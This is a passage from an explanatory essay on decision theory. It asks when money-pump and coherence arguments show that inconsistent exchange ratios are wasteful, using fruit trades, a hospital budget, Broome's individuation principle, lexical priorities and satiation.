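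Indivisibility did little harm in this example, but it made the best plan look very inconsistent. The plan includes a program that costs about £7,200 and takes more than 7 hours of theatre time per QALY, yet leaves out hip replacements for one group of patients, which cost about £2,900 and take 1.4 hours per QALY. No positive prices for money and theatre time could justify both decisions, because the hip replacements use less of both per QALY. But the hip replacements are also a larger program, and including them in place of the other program would exceed the available theatre time by about 800 hours and the budget by nearly £8 million.

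A health service can often fund part of a program by changing who qualifies for it. Dakin and Tsiachristas give the example of joint replacement, where the service could adjust how severe a patient's symptoms must be until the number of operations fits the budget. Patients with milder symptoms may gain less from surgery, so returns aren't constant across the program. Dakin and Tsiachristas suggest dividing patients into groups within which returns are roughly constant, and deciding about each group separately. Dividing patients doesn't help with things like MRI machines, which a hospital has to buy whole.

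### Offers that repeat

An agent that gets the same offers many times doesn't need to be able to take fractions of them. Suppose Robert has $1 million a year, gets a new version of each of his three options every year, and can save unspent money.

| Years | Lives saved if he funds B and C every year | Most lives he could save with pooled budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 |
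| 4 | 56 | 57 |
| 5 | 70 | 73 |

Over five years, the best plan is to fund A five times and either B or C four times. This uses exactly $5 million and saves 73 lives, the same as funding A and 0.8 of B every year. He can do this without borrowing if he funds only A in the first year and saves the remaining $400,000. In each of the next four years, he funds A and B for $1.1 million, taking the extra $100,000 from his savings. His choices over the five years fit a single price of $71,429 per life, at which he always funds A and is indifferent between funding and not funding B or C.

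So the same choices can be optimal in one year and wasteful over five. To tell whether Robert made a mistake by funding B and C and refusing A, an observer would need to know whether the options would return and whether he could save money between years. Decision-makers in his position often can't save. Dakin and Tsiachristas point out that many health care decision-makers have fixed annual budgets, and that hospitals generally can't carry forward staff time or theatre time.

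Repeating the trades once is enough to leave Alice with less than she could have had. Suppose she takes 8 apples and 1 orange to the market on each of two days and makes the same two trades each day. She ends up with 4 apples and 4 oranges. If her only trade over the two days had been a single 8-for-2 exchange, she would have ended up with 8 apples and 4 oranges. With the square-root utility function, she would see this in advance if the fruit keeps overnight. If she has to eat each day's fruit before the next day, she can't combine the fruit from both days, and her original choices are still the best available.

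How much a counterparty can gain from a pump also depends on how often it can be repeated. *Money pumping*, a post about which preferences are open to exploitation, distinguishes between strong and weak pumps. A strong pump leaves both parties with what they started with, apart from the payment, so the counterparty can repeat it immediately. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, apart from the payment, but a lottery may have been drawn in the meantime, in which case the counterparty has to wait for a similar situation.

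Like Karim, Alice is safe from both kinds of pump if she accepts only trades that improve her position under one fixed ranking, such as her square-root utility. This holds for any number of all-or-nothing trades, however inconsistent her ratios look.

### Many small offers

A long list of different options has much the same effect as repetition if each option is small compared with the total. Robert can always find a best plan that divides at most one option. If a plan divides two, he can move money from the worse value to the better until the better is fully funded or the worse is dropped, and this never reduces the number of lives saved.

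The best plan with fractions divides only one option, which limits how much Robert can lose by funding only whole options. If he drops the divided option, he loses fewer lives than it would have saved in full. If no option on the list saves more than 10 lives, he falls short of the best plan by fewer than 10, whether that plan saves 15 lives or 15,000. In his three-option budget, dropping the divided option reduces the lives saved from 14.6 to 9, which is a large loss only because each option is so big.

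Each additional resource limit can require dividing one more option. Dakin and Tsiachristas limit both money and operating theatre time, and their best plan funds two programs in part, one at 97% and the other at 92%.

The Shapley–Folkman lemma, stated in Starr's (2010) lecture notes, extends this reasoning to any number of goods. An all-or-nothing offer gives an agent two options, no change or the whole vector. If the offer were divisible, the agent could also choose any point on the straight line between them. This would make the set of options convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Applied to offers, the lemma implies that if an agent could reach an outcome by dividing all its offers, it could also reach that outcome by dividing at most *N* of them, where *N* is the number of goods. Alice trades two kinds of fruit, so she never needs to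 divide more than two offers, even if she has received a thousand.

A related theorem bounds the distance between any outcome an agent could reach by dividing offers and the nearest outcome it could reach with whole offers. For each offer, there is a smallest ball that contains both the result of accepting it and the result of declining it. Let *L* be the radius of the largest of these balls. The distance is then at most *L*√*N*, where *N* is the number of kinds of goods. Alice's largest offer is 8 apples for 2 oranges, so *L* is about 4.1 and the distance is at most about 5.8 pieces of fruit.

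This doesn't help someone who has only 8 apples. But the distance doesn't grow with the number of offers, so it matters less as Alice trades more. Suppose she trades so much that dividing her offers could give her 100 more apples and 100 more oranges than she ended up with. Some selection of whole offers would then give her at least 94 more of each. So if her ratios are inconsistent on a large enough scale, and dividing offers could get her more of both fruits, her outcome is dominated even if she can't divide any offer.

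*Quasi-Equilibria in Markets with Non-Convex Preferences* (Starr, 1969) applies this mathematics to whole markets. A market is in equilibrium if, at the current prices, people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell. The standard proofs that such prices exist assume that people's preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Someone who would be equally happy with a piano or a motorbike but has no use for half of each does not have convex preferences. As prices change, this person switches abruptly from wanting one to wanting the other, and there may be no price at which supply matches demand.

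Starr showed that the resulting mismatch has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of traders. In a market with thousands of people, some can buy pianos and others motorbikes, so the mismatch is small compared with the total amount traded. But this result applies to the market as a whole, and someone with one piano to sell still has to sell all of it or none.

### Lotteries

People can also divide an indivisible good by giving each person a chance of getting it. Weinstein and Zeckhauser use this method to share five goods between two people, one of whom must get at least half of the bundle's value, as that person judges it. They give each person two goods and hold a lottery for the fifth, with a two-thirds chance for one person and a one-third chance for the other. They consider lotteries "clearly inappropriate" for public projects.

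Nisan's *A fungibility theorem* (2013) relies on lotteries to show that an agent with several values should trade them off at fixed rates. The agent cares about a finite list of things, such as its own welfare, its family's welfare and the survival of civilization. It chooses a policy for the rest of its life, and each policy leads to an expected amount of each value. The theorem needs a convexity condition, which says that for any two policies and any weighted average of their expected amounts, some policy yields that average.

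If this condition holds, and no available policy would give the agent more of one value without giving it less of another, then the agent's policy maximizes some weighted sum of its values. The weights can't be negative, and the ratio between any two of them is the rate at which the agent should trade one value for the other. *Proof of fungibility theorem* derives the weights from a separating hyperplane, much like the proof about Alice's trades. Some weights may be zero, so the problem with zero prices can arise here too.

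The agent can meet the convexity condition by choosing between two policies at random. If Alice flips a coin to decide whether to make the 8-for-2 trade, and makes no other trades, she ends up with either 8 apples and 1 orange or 0 apples and 3 oranges. That averages 4 apples and 2 oranges, which is 2 more apples and the same number of oranges as she gets from making both trades.

But if Alice maximizes the expected value of her square-root utility, the coin flip is worth 7.29 to her, less than the 7.50 she gets from two of each fruit. Half of the trade would give her 4 apples and 2 oranges for certain, which is worth 8.08. A lottery can therefore replace divisibility only if the agent cares about the expected amount of each good. Nisan's theorem assumes this about every value on the agent's list.

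If Robert wants to save as many lives as possible on average, a bet would be better than funding B and C, which saves 14. After funding A, he could bet the remaining $400,000 at fair odds for an 80% chance of having $500,000, then fund B if he won. He would have an 80% chance of saving 16 lives and would otherwise save 9, for an average of 14.6. Someone who prefers to save 14 lives for certain would still choose B and C, and would not be wasting anything by their own standards. Robert would also need someone to take the bet. If he could only randomize among plans he can already afford, his average would never exceed 14.

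A commenter on Nisan's post objected that the weights may depend on which options are available. This happens with Robert's budget if he can divide his options. With $1 million, his best plan funds part of B, so his price per life is $71,429. With $500,000, his best plan funds five-sixths of A, so the price is $66,667. The reply was that the agent could choose one policy in advance for all the situations it might face, weighted by how likely they are, and that a single set of weights would then be enough. For Robert, this would mean pooling his budgets, which he can do only if he can move money between situations.

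### The smallest possible payment

A money pump can fail because money is indivisible too. In Yudkowsky's version of the pump, someone with circular preferences about pizza pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, then gets the mushroom pizza back after two free swaps.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that someone's preference between pizzas might be real but not worth a penny. He suggests imagining a stronger preference in that case, such as not wanting one's house to be burned down. This shows that circular preferences about important things are expensive, but it doesn't show how to extract money from someone whose preferences about pizza are weak.

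If a payment is too small to make, a counterparty could try enlarging the trade. Suppose a caterer would pay a hundredth of a penny to have pineapple instead of mushroom on one pizza. The caterer can't pay that little, but if the preference is equally strong for every pizza in an order of 1,000, the swap is worth 10 pence and the caterer would pay a penny for it. This works only if the preference grows with the size of the order, which a preference about one pizza doesn't guarantee.

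In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson explicitly assumes that a small enough payment exists. He defines a souring of an option as an otherwise identical option that is worse in some respect the agent cares about. He then assumes that if you prefer one option to another, you also prefer some souring of the first option to the second. For example, if you prefer pineapple to mushroom, you would pay at least some tiny amount to get pineapple instead. Without this assumption, an agent with circular preferences could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything. A souring can involve any loss that matters to the agent, not just a loss of money.

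Gustafsson recognizes that the assumption seems to rule out agents that care only about things with a smallest unit, such as coins. He proposes that these agents pay with a lottery. Someone who won't pay a penny to swap pizzas might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a penny. The agent then loses money only some of the time, but the exploiter still risks nothing.

The short post *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* challenges the lottery version, arguing that arbitrarily small probabilities don't exist in practice any more than arbitrarily small coins do. To offer someone a lottery, you need a physical process that produces the right probability. About 30 coin flips are enough for a one-in-a-billion chance, but no one could flip enough coins for a probability of one divided by Graham's number, which is too large to write out in ordinary notation. An agent could therefore have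 circular preferences so weak that it would refuse even the smallest payment anyone could arrange.

The post also concedes that such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one indifferent between the options. One commenter suggested that a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of having to pay $1 would be small enough for practical purposes. The reply was that only the agent's preferences determine what is small enough. If swaps were free, the agent would go around the circle any number of times, whereas an indifferent agent would have no reason to start.

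Both points seem correct. The agent has circular preferences and can still avoid the pump, so a proof that every circular preference is open to exploitation would need Gustafsson's assumption or something similar. But if the agent won't accept even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 to make a swap, the swap is worth less than a billionth of a dollar to it, and it can avoid the pump only because it cares so little which option it has.

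Whether inconsistent exchange ratios can be exploited also depends on the smallest unit of payment. Suppose Alice will give 4 apples for an orange and will sell an orange for as few as 3.9 apples. If she trades one orange at a time for whole apples, a buyer has to pay her 4 apples, so she loses nothing by buying an orange and reselling it. If she trades ten oranges at a time at the same ratios, she buys them for 40 apples, sells them for 39, and loses an apple each time.

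## When two units count as the same good

Alice's three trades leave her with a net loss of three apples only if all the apples are alike. If the apples she gave away differ from the ones she received in a way that matters to her, they don't cancel out, even if she can divide every offer as finely as she likes.

"Fungible" can mean that units of a good are interchangeable, so any apple will do as well as any other. Yudkowsky uses the word this way in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* when he calls money fungible. It can also mean that different goods can compensate for one another, so enough apples would make up for losing an orange. Nisan's fungibility theorem is about compensation, since it concerns the rates at which an agent should trade off its values.

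The theorem about Alice's trades requires units of each good to be interchangeable, but it doesn't require that extra apples can make up for fewer oranges, because the proof only adds apples to apples and oranges to oranges. Prices appear only in the conclusion, and an agent's choices can fit them even if the agent thinks nothing could make up for losing an orange.

### Clean apples and wormy apples

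A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared a strategy that yields two clean apples with one that yields three apples, two of which have worms. Someone who counts only apples would say the second strategy dominates the first, but the commenter might choose the first. Suppose, similarly, that Alice's original 8 apples are wormy and all the apples she receives are clean.

| Trade | One kind of apple (apples, oranges) | Two kinds (clean, wormy, oranges) |
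|---|---|---|
| 8 apples for 2 oranges | (−8, +2) | (0, −8, +2) |
| 1 orange for 2 apples | (+2, −1) | (+2, 0, −1) |
| 1 orange for 3 apples | (+3, −1) | (+3, 0, −1) |
| Total | (−3, 0) | (+5, −8, 0) |

Alice has exchanged 8 wormy apples for 5 clean ones. Keeping her original fruit would have given her more wormy apples but fewer clean ones, so it doesn't dominate trading. Her trades now have supporting prices, such as 1 for a wormy apple, 3 for a clean apple and 5 for an orange. At those prices, the three trades gain her 2, 1 and 4.

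Splitting apples into two goods doesn't excuse everything Alice might do. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 wormy apples, and her second only if it is worth at most 2 clean ones. A clean apple must therefore be worth at least 2 wormy ones. Suppose someone offers her 2 clean apples for 3 wormy ones and she refuses. Her choices are inconsistent again, because she could have taken that offer, skipped the sale of an orange for 2 apples, and made only half of the 8-for-2 trade. She would then have had one more wormy apple and the same number of clean apples and oranges. (This counts as a gain only if she has some use for wormy apples, such as making cider.)

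Splitting a good can remove an inconsistency but can't create one. If some set of prices supports an agent's choices when all apples count as one good, those choices are still supported after apples are split into clean and wormy, as long as both kinds keep the original apple price. Lumping goods together can make sensible choices look wasteful, so an observer who finds an inconsistency should check whether the agent distinguishes between goods that the observer has counted as one.

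The reader was imagining an observer who corrects someone's trades to bring in more fruit but can't tell that the extra apples have worms. Another commenter replied that a preference for clean apples belongs in the description of what the agent wants, and that the argument still works once it is included. Yudkowsky's essay also allows for a preference for particular apples. So they agree about the theorem, but an outsider who wants to apply it needs to know which differences between apples matter to Alice.

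A counterparty's gain also doesn't show that Alice lost. If the strangers who traded with her don't mind worms, they are three apples better off in total. Alice is better off too, because she cares about a difference they ignore.

### Gifts, earmarks and journeys

Two physically identical units can have different histories. Suppose Alice sells an orange for 2 apples but refuses 10 apples for another orange, which was a gift from her grandmother. If all oranges are one good, she has missed out on 8 apples, because she could have sold the gift and kept the other orange. But if she values the gift because it came from her grandmother, she would lose something by selling it that a count of her fruit doesn't include.

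Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher James Dreier, in which a stolen $100 differs from $100 received as a gift. Filipović accepts that these are different goods, because a person could choose between them and get either one whatever else was on offer. A shop would accept both, but the person spending the money may care how they got it.

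Labels can also make some dollars a different good from others. Suppose a couple have $1,000 in a holiday fund that earns 2% a year and owe $1,000 on a credit card that charges 20%. If we write each trade as (change in dollars now, change in dollars next year), they accept (−1,000, +1,020) by leaving the money in the fund and refuse (−1,000, +1,200) by not paying off the card. Using the fund to pay off the card would reverse the first trade and make the second, for a total of (0, +180), which would leave them $180 better off next year. But if holiday dollars and other dollars are separate goods, the +1,000 and −1,000 don't cancel, and no pure gain is available.

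The couple might have a good reason for the label, such as knowing they would run up the card again if they paid it off. If they have no such reason, calling the dollars different doesn't make the $180 any less useful to them. Economists have used experiments and records of household spending on petrol to study how people treat labelled money.

With journeys, the difference can lie in what happened along the way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to get to Paris and then pays to get back, because they want to spend some time there and then go home. A record of only money and location would make this look like a money pump, since the traveller paid twice to end up where they started. If the record also includes time spent in each place, a three-day trip costing $400 is (−$400, +3 days in Paris, −3 days at home),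 which is an ordinary purchase.

Yudkowsky's essay borrows Steve Omohundro's example of a traveller who wastes a lot of time in taxis because they prefer Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Someone touring the three cities could take the same taxis in the same order without wasting anything, and an observer who saw only the journeys couldn't tell the two travellers apart.

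### How fine descriptions can excuse anything

Observers can make almost any behaviour consistent if they may split goods as finely as they like. Suppose they count goods in different offers as different goods, so that apples Alice gave up at noon do not cancel against apples she received at one o'clock. Any trade she accepted then makes sense if what she received was valuable enough, and any trade she refused makes sense if what she would have given up was valuable enough. She can still go wrong by giving something away for nothing or refusing something free, but an observer could excuse this too by adding a good such as the pleasure of giving.

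Grace discusses a general version of this problem, which she attributes to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A creature that just twitches on the ground is maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else. If consistency is compatible with any behaviour, then we seem to learn nothing about how an agent will behave from knowing that it is consistent.

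Grace replies that whether a creature is consistent depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can describe it as consistent. In her example, an automated assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants a good membership and wants to save money, but weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could explain its choices by supposing that it likes agreeing to things.

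This answer requires some way to learn an agent's preferences other than watching its choices. Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what inside a creature corresponds to a preference. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle on one and drive off. Someone who could talk to both couples would know the difference immediately, but an economist with only a list of purchases is more like a passer-by who sees only the parked cars.

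Even a sincere distinction between two units can be wasteful if someone else bears part of the cost. Grace imagines an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. She thinks the agent has no reason of its own to change, because a red ball on Tuesday is a different good to it. But if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday, you and the AI together could have done better.

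### Broome's restriction

The philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes. He was concerned with circular choices, where it matters whether two options are really the same, as it does for exchange ratios. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered a big apple and a small one, with the host getting whichever is left, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices form a circle if a big apple is always the same option, but not if taking the bigger of two apples from the host counts as a separate option.

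The same method works for someone with no good reason. Filipović describes Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can defend himself by claiming that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different options. Anyone with circular preferences could do the same, so a rule against such preferences would no longer exclude anything.

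As Filipović reports, Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) proposes a principle of individuation in which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In another version, the agent may distinguish any outcomes but must be indifferent between them unless a preference would be rational. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition.

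For example, Alice may count clean and wormy apples as separate goods because it is rational to prefer clean ones. Suppose instead that the apples differ only in the time of day she traded them, and that this gives her no reason to prefer some to others. Under the principle of individuation, they are one good, and she has lost three apples. Under the requirement of indifference, they may be two goods, but both must have the same price. She gave up 8 apples and received 5, so at that price her trades together are worth minus three apples, and no prices can support all of them.

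Broome's restriction blocks Herb's excuse but makes the argument less simple, because someone now has to judge which differences between apples Alice can rationally care about. The original argument about fruit seemed not to require any judgement about what she should want. Broome accepted this consequence and used it against the view, associated with David Hume, that preferences are irrational only if they conflict with one another or rest on a false belief.

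It can also be hard to tell which differences are enough to make two outcomes distinct. In Broome's main example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly. If that is true, Broome allows him to treat staying at home instead of climbing and staying at home instead of visiting Rome as different outcomes.

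Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would merely feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason, it is unclear why Herb's dislike of holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen isn't one too. If it isn't good enough, Maurice can reasonably ask why he should give up an option he would enjoy more.

Dreier tried to avoid such judgements by asking about imaginary choices. Maurice can't actually choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when Rome is the only alternative", because offering him mountaineering makes it an alternative. But he can imagine the choice, and if he would rather stay at home in that case, his explanation fits his preferences. Filipović objects that Herb could have matching preferences about imaginary choices and so pass the same test. Mamou adds that an agent might have to work through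 many imaginary comparisons before it could settle what its options are.

Mamou proposes that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim that three options cover everything relevant, or that four do, but not both. Choosing the right description is left to a separate theory. This stops people from changing the description after the fact. But Filipović points out that Herb cares about which shares he turned down, so a complete description of what matters to him would still make his preferences consistent.

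When people can trade goods for each other, their choices can help show which units count as the same good, without anyone having to decide what it is rational to want. If Alice claims that clean apples are worth at least twice as much as wormy ones, anyone can offer her a swap and see whether she acts accordingly. The same test works for her grandmother's orange. But nobody can offer Herb "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" in exchange for "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", so no trade would test his claim. Broome's restriction, or something like it, is needed mainly for goods that people can't trade in this way.

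#### Descriptions and pumps

Filipović would avoid fine descriptions and define options as things people can choose and exchange regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then a single option for Maurice, and his preferences really are circular. Filipović concludes that circular preferences can sometimes be rational, which most decision theorists would reject.

One reason for this approach is that Maurice can still lose money under a finer description, even though his preferences between the four finely described outcomes don't form a circle. Suppose he starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a dollar to swap it for Rome, and another to stay at home instead. Someone then offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third dollar to go, and has the trip he started with.

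Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Maurice could stay at home without being cowardly until the last offer, which took that away before he agreed to anything. Filipović replies that the exploiter has used no hidden knowledge or other unfair advantage, and that a money-pump argument has little practical value if it doesn't cover this kind of trading.

Broome seems right that this isn't a pump in the usual sense, because Maurice never accepted the step that made him worse off. But the money is still gone. Even when a description makes someone's preferences consistent, that person can still lose what they have, particularly if part of its value depends on what other people offer them.

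### Goods that nothing can replace

Someone with lexical priorities cares about one good so much that no amount of another makes up for losing any of it. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only to break ties. If Alice puts oranges first, she accepts any offer that gives her more orange and refuses any that leaves her with less. She considers apples only when an offer doesn't change how much orange she has.

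This doesn't lead her to waste fruit. Undoing an offer she accepted, or adding one she refused, can never give her more oranges. If a rearrangement leaves her oranges unchanged, it involves only offers that didn't affect them, and she already chose more apples in those. So no rearrangement yields a pure gain, and by the theorem, supporting prices exist for any finite list of her decisions.

Suppose that she gives 8 apples for 2 oranges and 1,000 apples for half an orange, but refuses to give up one orange for a million apples. All three decisions fit a price of 2 million apples per orange. If she later refuses 3 million apples for an orange, the price has to be higher. No single price fits every offer she could receive, because no number of apples would persuade her to give up an orange. But an observer who has seen only finitely many offers can always find a price that fits them, and might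 wrongly conclude that enough apples would persuade her.

Robert is a similar case. He thinks no amount of money makes up for a life, yet his decisions fit a price per life. People who insist that nothing can compensate for a death can therefore still agree that a hospital should spend at a consistent rate.

Lexical priorities violate continuity, one of the axioms in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that certain preferences between lotteries amount to maximizing expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* states the axiom for any three lotteries that an agent ranks from best to worst. Some mixture of the best and worst must be better than the middle one, and some other mixture must be worse. Suppose Alice ranks an orange above an apple and an apple above nothing, and compares gambles first by their expected number of oranges. She then prefers even a one-in-a-billion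 chance of an orange to a certain apple, so no mixture of an orange and nothing is worse than the apple. The post also points out that the theorem makes no reference to dominated strategies or exploitation. Violating continuity therefore doesn't by itself show that Alice has wasted anything.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether any argument of this kind rules out lexical priorities. The main answer was no, because they are a limiting case of ordinary utility. Suppose Alice's utility is the number of oranges plus 1/*a* times the number of apples, so that it takes *a* apples to replace one orange. As *a* grows without limit, her ranking approaches one that puts oranges first. Setting *a* to 2 million gives the exchange ratio that fitted her three decisions.

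Someone else in the discussion proposed a game meant to trap an agent with lexical priorities into waiting too long. The player can stop at any time *t* between 0 and 1. They receive 1 + *t* units of the most important good with probability 1 − *t*, and nothing otherwise. Another participant pointed out that the expected amount is 1 − *t*², which is highest at *t* = 0, so the agent would stop immediately. The proposer agreed that the example didn't work.

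A more practical objection in the same discussion was that the less important goods would almost never affect a decision. They matter only when two options offer exactly the same expected amount of the most important good, which almost never happens in real life. If Alice puts her own survival above any amount of fruit, for example, she can't go to the market for apples when the walk adds even slightly to her risk of dying. Since making decisions takes effort, an agent like this might do better to ignore the less important goods. Most people who say that nothing could make up for some loss still go to the market, so their choices fit a high but finite exchange ratio better than a lexical priority.

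Lexical priorities can also leave an agent with very little of any other good. A trader could get all of Alice's apples for a sliver of orange, then do the same with any apples she acquired later. This isn't a pump, because Alice gets some orange in each trade and ends up better off by her own ranking.

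## Unwanted goods and satiation

Losing three apples hurts Alice only if she wants apples. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* includes this proviso, and a reader pointed out in the comments that without it, each of Alice's trades can be an improvement. This happens if, for example, she dislikes fruit and an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7.

| Alice holds | Value of apples | Value of oranges | Total |
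|---|---|---|---|
| 8 apples, 1 orange | −16 | −7 | −23 |
| 0 apples, 3 oranges | 0 | −21 | −21 |
| 2 apples, 2 oranges | −4 | −14 | −18 |
| 5 apples, 1 orange | −10 | −7 | −17 |

She ends up 6 better off, which is what it is worth to her to be rid of three apples.

Her exchange ratios also stop conflicting when fruit is a nuisance, because each trade's limit on the value of an orange is reversed. Giving 8 apples for 2 oranges makes sense if an orange is at most 4 times as bad as an apple, and giving an orange for 3 apples makes sense if it is at least 3 times as bad. Any ratio between 3 and 4 fits all three trades, and with the reader's numbers it is 3.5.

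Most of the proof still holds in the counterexample, but having more fruit no longer implies being better off. The conditions on her three trades still add up to −3*a* ≥ 0, where *a* is the price of an apple, but this is impossible only if *a* is positive. If *a* is −2, the inequality becomes 6 ≥ 0, which is true. She could also still have kept three more apples by not trading.

If each piece of fruit has a fixed value for her, this defence works only if she dislikes both kinds or doesn't care about either. If she liked oranges and disliked apples, she wouldn't sell an orange for 2 apples. If she liked apples and disliked oranges, she wouldn't give up 8 apples for 2 oranges.

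An observer who knows that Alice dislikes fruit can still use the theorem by counting the fruit she gets rid of. Her trades become (+8, −2), (−2, +1) and (−3, +1), and prices of 2 and 7 support all of them. The observer can similarly test the consistency of a city that pays to have its rubbish removed by treating tonnes removed as the good.

### Throwing goods away

Economists often rule out negative values by assuming free disposal, which means that an agent can discard any amount of a good without penalty. With free disposal, Alice would have thrown out all her fruit, since having none is worth 0 to her and her final holdings are worth −17. More generally, extra units of a good can't make an agent worse off if the agent can discard them. The proof of the theorem uses the same option to rule out negative prices.

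Alice may already be able to dispose of fruit by giving it to the strangers who trade with her. Someone willing to pay 2 apples for an orange would presumably accept the orange for nothing. If Alice dislikes fruit, she should hand over the orange and refuse the apples. Her trades therefore fit the reader's numbers only if the strangers insist on giving her something in return, perhaps because they dislike fruit too.

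Some things are hard to throw away. Gustafsson's coffee drinker can leave a second lump of sugar in the saucer, but not after someone has stirred it into the cup, and nobody can discard a debt. If disposal costs money, a good can be worth less than zero, but having it can't be worse than paying to get rid of it. Suppose Alice has to pay the same small fee for each piece of fruit she throws out. If she sells an orange for 2 apples, she has two pieces to throw out instead of one, so dislike of fruit no longer explains that trade. It would explain all three trades only if an orange cost 3 to 4 times as much to throw out as an apple.

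Free disposal restores only part of the original conclusion. Alice would have been at least as well off with three more apples, because she could have thrown them out, but she wouldn't necessarily have been better off.

### More apples than Alice can use

Suppose Alice can eat 5 apples before they rot and has no use for more, so she is satiated at 5 apples. If she goes from 8 apples to 5, she is no worse off, even though the strangers have gained three.

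The strangers' gain doesn't mean they exploited Alice. In *There are no coherence theorems*, an agent is exploited when it loses something it values and someone else gains from the loss. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes the usual victim of a pump as "financially worse off and better off in no respect". Alice is no worse off, so the three apples were in effect a gift. She might be pleased that someone will eat them. If the strangers were her rivals, their gain could bother her, but then she would be losing something other than apples.

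Satiation is different from valuing each additional apple less. Under the square-root utility function used earlier for indivisible offers, going from 8 apples and 1 orange to 5 apples and 1 orange reduces Alice's utility from 7.13 to 6.54. She would lose utility even if the value of apples had an upper limit. If *n* apples were worth *n*/(*n* + 1), their value would never reach 1, but the same change would still reduce the value of her apples from 0.89 to 0.83.

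Satiation also doesn't explain why Alice made the trades. If she has one steady ranking of holdings and no trade made her worse off, each holding was at least as good as the one before. But her final holding is exactly as good as her first, so all four must be equally good. She would have to be just as happy with 3 oranges and no apples as with 2 of each, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

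#### Repeating the trades

A counterparty who repeats the three trades takes 3 apples from Alice in each round, but Alice needs 8 apples to begin a round. If she starts with 20, she falls to 17, 14, 11, 8 and then 5, and the counterparty has to stop. The counterparty has gained 15 apples that Alice had no use for. Repeating the whole trades can't leave her with fewer than 5 apples unless she started with fewer.

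If the trades can be scaled down, the second round hurts her. She starts it with 5 apples and 1 orange, and trades the 5 apples for 1.25 oranges. She then sells 0.625 of an orange for 1.25 apples and another 0.625 for 1.875 apples. This leaves her with 1 orange and 3.125 apples, so she has lost 1.875 apples that she would have eaten. A third round would leave her with fewer than 2 apples.

If Alice can split her trades and still wants oranges, even the first round leaves her worse off than she could have been. She could have made only three-eighths of the 8-for-2 trade and neither orange sale, and ended up with 5 apples and 1.75 oranges. Her surplus apples were no use as food, but she could have exchanged them for three-quarters of an orange. If she can make only whole trades, no selection of them gives her at least 5 apples and more than 1 orange. So satiation protects her in the first round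 only if the offers are also indivisible.

### One good that Alice always wants

A good can matter to someone who doesn't want it for itself. Robert doesn't care about money, but if he wastes any of his hospital budget while he still has programs to fund, he saves fewer lives. If he could instead fund every program on his list with $80 million of his $100 million, he could waste the other $20 million without losing a life. His choices might then fail the test for consistent ratios, but the only pure gain available to him would be money he can't use.

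The argument therefore works if the agent always wants more of at least one good, and some rearrangement would give it more of that good and the same amount of everything else.

Farkas's lemma gives an exact version of this condition. Suppose the good that the agent always wants is money, and take one extra dollar as the target. For any finite list of decisions, exactly one of these statements is true:

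- Some rearrangement in non-negative multiples gives the agent one more dollar and leaves every other good unchanged.
- There are prices at which every accepted offer is worth at least zero and every refused offer at most zero, with a positive price for a dollar and a positive, negative or zero price for each other good.

This version doesn't require free disposal or any assumption about whether the agent likes the other goods. Suppose Alice pays $1 to have four apples taken away, then pays $1 to get four apples back. In apples and dollars, the trades are (−4, −1) and (+4, −1), which add up to (0, −2). She has paid $2 to end up with as many apples as she started with, which is a waste whether she likes apples or hates them, unless she wanted some time without them.

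Money is useful here because it measures Alice's other preferences. The amount she will pay to gain or lose an apple shows whether she likes apples, and how much. For this to work, money has to add up across decisions, so that paying $1 twice means paying $2, and Alice has to prefer more money to less, all else equal. The first property requires dollars to be fungible, and the second is monotonicity for a single good.

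Alice's original trades leave her worse off than she could have been if she always wants more apples or always wants more oranges. If she always wants more apples, it doesn't matter what she thinks of oranges, because undoing all three trades returns three apples and leaves her oranges unchanged. If she always wants more oranges, she could have had three-quarters of an orange more and the same number of apples. If she wanted only plums, she would have lost nothing, because no rearrangement of the trades would give her another plum.

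#### Preferences that never fall but may be flat

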